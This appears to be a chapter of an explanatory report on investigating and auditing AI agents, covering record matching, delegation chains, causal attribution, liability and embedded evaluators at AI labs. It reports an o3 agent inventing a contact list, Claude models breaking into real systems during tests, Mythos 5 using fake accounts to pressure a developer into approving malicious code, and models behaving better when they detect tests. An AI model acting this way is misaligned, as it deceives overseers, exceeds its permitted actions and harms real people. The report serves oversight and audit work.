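### Matching both sides' records

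A list built from the agent's own files is only as reliable as those files. The investigator can check it by asking each counterparty for its records and comparing the two sets:

1. Find exchanges that both sides clearly recorded, and use them to measure the difference between the two clocks.
2. Pair entries that share an identifier, such as an order number.
3. Pair the remaining entries by content, amount and time, using each entry only once.
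4. Compare the details within each pair, and list the entries left over.

| Mismatch | Innocent explanation | Suspicious explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent recorded the exchange | The counterparty lost its log, or the request never arrived | The agent or its operator invented the entry | Records of a courier or payment firm |
| Only the counterparty recorded it | The agent's log is incomplete after a crash | Someone deleted the entry, the agent used an undisclosed channel, or the counterparty invented the exchange | Gaps in the numbering of the agent's log; its other accounts |
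| The times differ | One clock is wrong | Someone backdated an entry | Whether all entries differ by the same amount |
| The details differ | The two sides use a term differently | Someone changed an entry | Stored hashes and the original messages |

If all the supplier's entries are seven minutes late, its clock is probably wrong. If only its out-of-stock notice has an odd time, someone may have changed that entry. Records can also differ in detail without anyone having tampered with them. Reid and colleagues point out that two organisations may use the same field name, such as "deadline" or "authorised", to mean different things.

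Mismatches are common even among professionals with a legal duty to keep good records. European rules generally require both sides of a derivatives trade to be reported, and data centres called trade repositories try to pair the reports. In February 2019 they paired 86% of reports on average, but the details matched in only 40%, according to A-Team Insight. New rules in 2024 introduced a common format. The share of unpaired reports fell from about 30% in mid-2024 to 10–12% at the end of 2025, according to the *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. For some discrepancies, the regulator cannot tell in advance which side made the error, so it has to approach both.

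If 10% of the shop's 200 sales had no matching entry, 20 sales would look suspicious even if everyone were honest. The pattern of the gaps is more informative than their number. Twenty gaps scattered over a month suggest poor record-keeping, while 20 on the day the supplier ran out of lamps deserve a closer look.

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes a way for an agent's owner to get records from the services the agent calls without asking for them. Each service would sign a receipt with its own key, encrypt the contents so that only the owner can read them, and publish the receipt in a public log. The owner could then check the agent's account against records that the agent cannot forge. A receipt is 467 bytes and takes about half a millisecond of computing to create.

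In the shop case, the owner who could read the receipts would be the missing operator. But the unencrypted part of each receipt shows which service signed it and a hash of the agent's access token. If police found the token on a seized server, they could hash it and search the log for a list of services the agent had used, though they could not read what it did there.

A log could withhold some receipts, and the ones it returned would still pass every check. A service could also sign a false receipt, or sign an old event again as if it were new. Receipts from other services help expose this, because a real delivery, for example, should also leave a record with a courier. No service had adopted the system when Figuera described it in May 2026.

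Comparing the two sides' records cannot reveal an exchange that both left out. If the agent and a supplier agreed to keep a deal secret, the investigator would need other evidence to discover it, such as a payment, a parcel or information from a third party.

### Where the chain from instruction to act breaks

To learn who was behind an exchange, the investigator has to follow the work back through each agent that delegated it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical break in this chain. Agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses an outside add-on to call another company's service. The log shows B's call, but not that A started the task or that B chose the add-on while working. The paper proposes measuring the fraction of actions for which the whole chain can be traced. If investigators could trace 150 of the shop's 200 sales back to an instruction from the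 operator, the figure would be 75%.

Several agents may also share one account, so the service's records cannot show which agent acted. An operator may stop the main agent while its sub-agents keep running, so a sale two days after the operator claims to have closed the shop doesn't prove that the operator is lying.

Shared message stores, like the board that the agents in the Hugging Face attack used, are harder to investigate because an agent can influence others without messaging them directly. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which several AI agents were organising an event. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file whose name suggested it was an export of the list. The other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over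 four days, although humans repeatedly told them it wasn't real. An investigator who read only the messages could miss the file that kept the search going.

Within one organisation, fairly simple controls would preserve most of the chain:

- Give every running copy of an agent its own identifier.
- Record who created each shared file, and on what evidence.
- Make a shutdown order stop the sub-agents too, and give each sub-agent an expiry time in case the order fails.

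Reid and colleagues want organisations to share a way to verify whom each agent acts for and a tamper-evident log that all participants trust. They also want each participant to sign its own part of the record. A signature makes the signer answerable for an entry but doesn't prove that the entry is true.

The signed delegation credentials described earlier show what each agent was allowed to do. *RAILS* (2026) would also have both agents sign the terms each time one delegates work to the other. The receiving agent's company could then hardly deny that it had accepted the job. This only works if every agent in the chain signs, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says this cannot always be enforced across different kinds of system. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no existing protocol can prove which human authorised a particular action after three or four handovers,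 and no standard makes different organisations' logs compatible.

If the logs are missing, investigators may still recover part of the chain from the text the agents wrote. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's output, so that someone with the key can tell which agent wrote each passage. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of the text correctly. But after the researchers removed all agent identifiers, it identified the right agent only 22–24% of the time. The operator has to set it up beforehand, so it wouldn't help with a fraudulent shop.

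### When no single agent made the difference

Even a complete record may not show who caused the harm. Researchers who study failures in groups of agents usually look for one decisive error. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines this error as the earliest action whose correction would have prevented the failure. Automated tools can help find it, but *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that they identify the faulty step much less accurately than the faulty agent.

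This definition resembles the "but for" test in law, under which an act is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. According to Open Casebook, the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, says a defendant can be liable only if their conduct was a factual cause of the harm.

The "but for" test can fail when several agents act together. Suppose the shop was honest and kept its takings in a wallet that paid out when any two of three agents, each from a different company, approved. A fake supplier asked for $18,000, and all three agents approved the payment. If any one of them had refused, the other two approvals would still have released the money. So no single agent's approval passes the test, and each company can say that its agent made no difference.

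Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this by making responsibility a matter of degree:

degree of responsibility = 1/(1+k)

Here k is the smallest number of other acts that would have to change before this one became decisive. For A, k is 1, because if B had refused, the payment would have needed approval from both A and C, and A's refusal would have stopped it. A's degree of responsibility is therefore one half, and the same reasoning gives one half for B and C. If only A and B had approved, each would already have been decisive, with k = 0 and a degree of 1.

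The three halves add up to one and a half, so the measure can't be used directly to divide the $18,000. It shows how close each act came to being decisive. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Five other votes would have to change before any one vote was decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is one sixth.

They define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility someone should have expected given what they knew. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have none, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of one tenth. When judging a company, it may be more useful to ask what it should have known, such as whether its agent often approved fake invoices.

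Courts also have alternatives to the "but for" test. Under Section 27 of the Restatement, as the Petrie-Flom Center (2022) quotes it, each of several acts is a cause if each would have been enough alone. In the wallet example, no approval was enough alone, because each needed one other. The legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test covers this case too. Under that test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. A's approval was necessary to the sufficient pair A and B, so it counts as a cause, and the other two approvals count for the same reason. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the NESS test with the formal approach.

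### HANSARD's graded attribution

An operator could create this situation on purpose by spreading a harmful act over several interchangeable agents so that none of them seems to matter. Sardianos and colleagues call this "attribution laundering", and they designed HANSARD's attribution method to expose it. The method reports causes, responsibility and accountability separately.

An investigator looks for causes by replaying the recorded events many times with one agent's act removed. If another agent would have stepped in to replace that act, the investigator can repeat the replay with that agent doing only what it actually did. Suppose agents A and C approved a payment and B stayed out, but B would have approved it if A had refused. If the investigator removes only A's approval, B approves instead and the payment still goes through. If B is also kept out, as in the actual events, removing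 A's approval stops the payment, so A was a cause.

HANSARD divides responsibility by the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It doesn't use 1/(1+k), because that formula requires supposing that other agents acted differently, such as B refusing when it had in fact approved. Applying the Shapley value to the wallet example means removing the three agents one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and crediting the agent whose removal first stops the payment. This is always the second agent removed, and each agent is second in two of the six orders, so each gets one third of the responsibility.

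A further number, the synergy residual, shows how much of the harm came from the combination:

ρ = (effect of removing all agents − sum of the effects of removing each one alone) / effect of removing all agents

Removing all three agents stops the payment, an effect of 1, while removing any one of them has an effect of 0. The residual is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, its highest value. The companies' claims that their agents made no difference are therefore evidence about how the system worked.

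The results change if the agents influenced each other. This table shows three versions of the wallet example, assuming every replay gives the same result.

| What happened | "But for" causes | 1/(1+k) | Shapley shares | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two approvals needed; all three agents decided independently | None | ½ each | ⅓ each | 1 |
| Two approvals needed; B and C copied A | A | A: 1; B and C: ½ each | A: ⅔; B and C: ⅙ each | 0 |
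| All three approvals needed | A, B and C | 1 each | ⅓ each | −2 |

Before doing any of these calculations, the investigator should therefore find out whether B and C could see A's decision. The investigator can't tell this from the wallet's rule alone, but might be able to from the messages or a replay.

Real replays of an incident vary in their results, so Sardianos and colleagues count an act as a cause only if the low end of a 95% confidence interval for its effect exceeds a threshold stated with the finding. If a search finds no cause, investigators have to report how far they searched, and the result doesn't clear anyone. Without sealed records from before the loss, even an exact-looking share of responsibility, such as one third, is only a hypothesis.

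Accountability then passes from the agents to the people or companies they acted for, depending on who could have foreseen the harm and who could have intervened. HANSARD does not give a verdict, partly because a study its designers cite found no formal measure that consistently matched human judgments of responsibility. Nobody has calibrated the residual either. A company that keeps spare agents so that its service survives a breakdown could get a high residual without trying to hide anything.

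### Who should be liable

Causing a loss doesn't automatically make someone liable for it. A court may also ask whether a company was careless, what it had promised and whether it could have foreseen the harm. California's AB 316 stops developers and users of AI from blaming the AI alone, but doesn't settle how they should divide the loss.

Some scholars would keep liability with the humans who use agents. Arbel and colleagues quote the law professor Jack Balkin, who argued that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. A user may be to blame for giving an agent a fraudulent task. For most other harm, the operator is a better candidate for blame, since it chooses the agent's tools and spending limits. But a small operator can't inspect the model for hidden faults and may be unable to pay for a large loss.

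Gabriel Weil, another law professor, has proposed using liability to make developers bear more of the risk of catastrophic harm. This view is appealing largely because a developer can fix a fault for all its customers at once. It is less persuasive when an operator gives a sound model access to a wallet and sets no spending limit.

Arbel and colleagues propose an A-corp that would hold the agent's assets, and victims could claim against those assets. Victims would then have a defendant even when no human had made a mistake, but suing it would help them only if the A-corp still had enough money to pay.

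Participants in a workshop described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) favoured deciding in advance who is responsible for each stage, for example through strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. They expected platforms to restrict what agents can do and demand stricter identification if the platforms are liable, and customers to be slower to use agents if they bear the risk themselves.

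Contracts could also limit how far responsibility spreads. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes "liability firebreaks" in long chains of agents. At each firebreak, an agent would have to either accept liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. Software can't pay for a loss, so a company or a fund would have to cover any liability the agent accepts.

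The best default for everyday losses is probably to let the victim recover the full amount from the operator, who can then claim against the developer or the other companies involved. A buyer who has lost $90 can't be expected to investigate three agents. American law can already accommodate this approach. Sebok explains in *Damages* that when two wrongful acts cause harm at the same time, both parties are liable for all or part of the damages.

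The formal measures could then help the companies settle with one another. If all three companies were at fault in the wallet example and their agents had decided independently, each company's Shapley share would be $6,000. If B and C had instead copied A, the shares would be $12,000 for A's company and $3,000 for each of the others. A court could choose different amounts, for instance if B's company had sold its agent as a safeguard against fake invoices.

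## Auditing agents before anything is suspected

In the wallet example, three agents lost $18,000 by approving a fake invoice. A routine audit might have revealed in time that they approved invoices without checking them. Suppose a retailer runs 30 web shops, each with its own AI agent, which together produce 60,000 sessions a quarter. Nobody has complained, but the retailer hires an auditor.

### How a routine audit runs

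The auditor starts with an inventory of the agents and doesn't rely on the retailer's own list. Every charge on the model vendor's bill and every rented machine, access token and payment account should be traceable to an agent on that list. A token that can't be traced to one may belong to an agent that somebody set up for a trial and forgot.

Gaps in an inventory can hide serious incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet, and reported three break-ins to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had left out a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company noticed the missing transcripts in August while preparing files for METR.

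Next the auditor draws a random sample of sessions and reads them for broken rules, such as selling goods that are out of stock. The retailer shouldn't choose the sessions, because even a cooperative company can choose badly, as reviewers from METR and Redwood found at OpenAI.

The auditor then compares the logs with outside records. They check 50 logged orders with the suppliers to see whether the agents did what the logs record, and look for 50 supplier invoices in the logs to see whether the logs are complete.

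To review permissions, the auditor lists what each agent may do, who approved it and when the agent last needed it. An agent that only answers customers shouldn't still hold a key for paying suppliers. The auditor can also test the limits, for example by having an agent with a $500 limit try to place a $501 order with a dummy supplier.

The audit report should go to someone who can switch off an agent, cancel its keys and refund customers. It should set a deadline for each repair, and the auditor should return to check. The retailer cannot fix some faults itself, such as a supplier's agent that sends false stock figures. Reid and colleagues therefore identify who can act on each risk they examine.

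### How many sessions to read

If 1% of sessions break the rules, each session drawn has a 99% chance of being clean. The chance that n sessions are all clean is 0.99ⁿ, and the auditor wants it to be no more than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07

The auditor needs 299 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. This number hardly depends on how many sessions there are in total, and would be about the same for 60 million as for 60,000.

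If 1% of sessions contain a violation, a reviewer who misses half of them will notice one in only 0.5% of sessions, and must read 598 sessions to have a 95% chance of noticing at least one. At five minutes a session, that takes about 50 hours instead of the 25 needed by a reviewer who misses none. To measure how many violations the reviewer misses, the auditor can add 20 sessions with known violations to the sample and count how many the reviewer reports.

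Even if a sample of 299 sessions contains no violations, the violation rate could still be about 1%. That would be 600 of the 60,000 sessions, and buyers would lose $54,000 if each of those sessions cost a buyer $90.

Violations may also come from one badly configured agent. Suppose one of the 30 agents cheats in every session but handles only 200 of the 60,000 sessions. A random sample of 299 sessions has about a 63% chance of including at least one of those 200. If the auditor instead reads ten sessions from each agent, 300 in total, the sample is certain to include sessions where that agent cheated.

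Random sampling is of little use for finding very rare events. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Even if the four incidents had filled 1,000 of those transcripts, a random sample of 299 would have had about a 0.06% chance of including one. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. Finding the known cases again is encouraging, but four cases are a small test, and a Claude model was judging the conduct of other Claude models.

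### Practising a trace

An operator can have good records and still be slow to find them. To test this, the auditor can plant a harmless incident and ask the usual investigators to trace it.

For example, a script places an order with a dummy shop, sends some messages and changes a memory file. It performs 120 actions in all, using the same model account and tools as the retailer's ordinary agents. The auditor keeps the true list. Forty days later, the investigators receive one saved chat message and the time it was sent, which is about what a cheated buyer would have. Only the auditor and a manager who can stop the drill know that it is one. The results might look like this:

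| Measure | Invented result | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find the account | 31 hours, of which 26 went on waiting for the vendor | Agree on an emergency contact at the vendor |
| Share of actions recovered | 96 of 120, or 80% | Start recording the six actions that no log ever covered |
| Records already lost | 18 actions, in logs deleted after 30 days | Keep those logs for longer |

The auditor should repeat the drill with different delays, because a trace that works the next day may fail after six months. Anthropic found its January break-in about seven months later. An operator that deleted transcripts after 30 days would have had no transcripts left to search.

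A drill can make an operator look better prepared than it is. The vendor has agreed in advance to help, so the 31 hours include no time for obtaining a warrant or dealing with a foreign court.

A script is also safer than an agent that chooses its own actions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

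### Auditors inside the AI companies

Audits at model vendors matter more than audits of a single operator, because vendors hold records of many agents and decide how the models behave. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about whether a vendor's monitors cover all its agents.

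For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the assessment.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic went further and announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what METR publishes, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). The company also works with SecureBio and Accenture, both named in its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), but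 evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed on November 16, announcing agreements for four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
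| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

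OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays before publication. Its principles for assessors include time to fix a problem before the public learns of it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is reasonable for a security hole, provided it has an end date.

Apollo's terms allow OpenAI to request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

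According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. The complete findings, including results the public can't see, go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them and also hears disputes.

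OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

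The ban on publishing results about internal-only models probably matters more than the Slack restriction. If the worst incidents arise early in development, the ban will leave the public least informed about the models most likely to cause them.

### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

METR's review of October 20, 2026 predates its new access, so it is an example of an audit based mostly on documents. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of its report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

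Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They could also compare the internal report with the public one, and examples Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

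Within months, a better model could overturn a conclusion that rests on the models' limited capability. The reviewers also could not search the transcripts for incidents that Anthropic had missed, so the review is better evidence about the company's argument than about its models.

METR reached a similar split verdict in May on a different section, about the risk of AI automating research. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate (METR, 2026). The company had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no".

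A later review with far more access found a more important discrepancy. In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had accelerated its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company considered it plausible that it had exceeded that factor, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

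Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing is premature because companies rarely make claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. This is a strong objection to audits of a model's dispositions, but it applies much less to the retailer's audit, since a supplier can confirm whether an agent ordered 50 lamps.

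### When a model recognises the test

An agent that can tell it is being tested may behave better than usual. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that a model's awareness of testing and oversight affects its behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

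In the AISI exercise, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models knew they were being tested. Either explanation would produce the same test scores, so the exercise left the question open.

Auditors may need many more tests if an agent can recognise when it is being tested. Suppose an agent breaks the rules in 1% of its ordinary sessions, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those. It will break the rules in only 0.2% of tests. A set of 299 tests, which would have a 95% chance of exposing a violation at the 1% rate, would have about a 45% chance, and the auditor would need about 1,500 tests for a 95% chance. If the agent recognised every test, no number of tests would expose a violation.

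The auditor can avoid most of this problem by sampling past sessions of ordinary work, because nobody had picked those sessions for review when the agent acted. Staged tests are still necessary for situations that rarely occur, such as a supplier offering the agent a bribe. The auditor should build these tests from real messages and compare the results with similar real sessions. If violations appear in 5 of 500 real sessions but in none of 500 tests, the auditor should put little trust in the test results.

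Telling an agent that it is in a test is not a solution, because the statement may be false. In all four break-ins that Anthropic examined, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

### Independence, confidentiality and cost

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that many of these ties would disqualify a financial auditor, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

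The last point is the most serious. METR depends on a contract, whereas a bank can't turn its examiners away, so only a regulator with compulsory powers can fully remove the reliance on goodwill. But Gyges goes too far in dismissing METR's work, since METR has repeatedly published findings that undercut Anthropic's case.

Financial ties can compromise an auditor too. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only its computing, equipment and workspace. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An assessor that might later be sold has a reason to stay on good terms with a potential buyer. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should help.

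Auditors can also become targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used a substantial amount of model credits, then probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information. An auditor that kept copies of several vendors' logs would be a much more valuable target, so it makes sense for auditors to work on the vendor's own machines. For the same reason, and to protect the customers whose conversations the auditor reads, the sample should be no larger than necessary.

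At an assumed $100 an hour, reading 299 sessions costs about $2,500. A retailer with 30 shops can afford that, but a shop with $18,000 in sales could lose much of its profit, and a fraudulent shop would not hire an auditor.

If a payment firm handles the money, it could run a simpler check on every new shop that an agent operates. The firm would ask for the courier's tracking numbers for the first ten orders and hold the payments until the parcels arrived. The fraudulent shop would have had no parcels to track, so the firm could have returned all $900 to the shop's first ten buyers.
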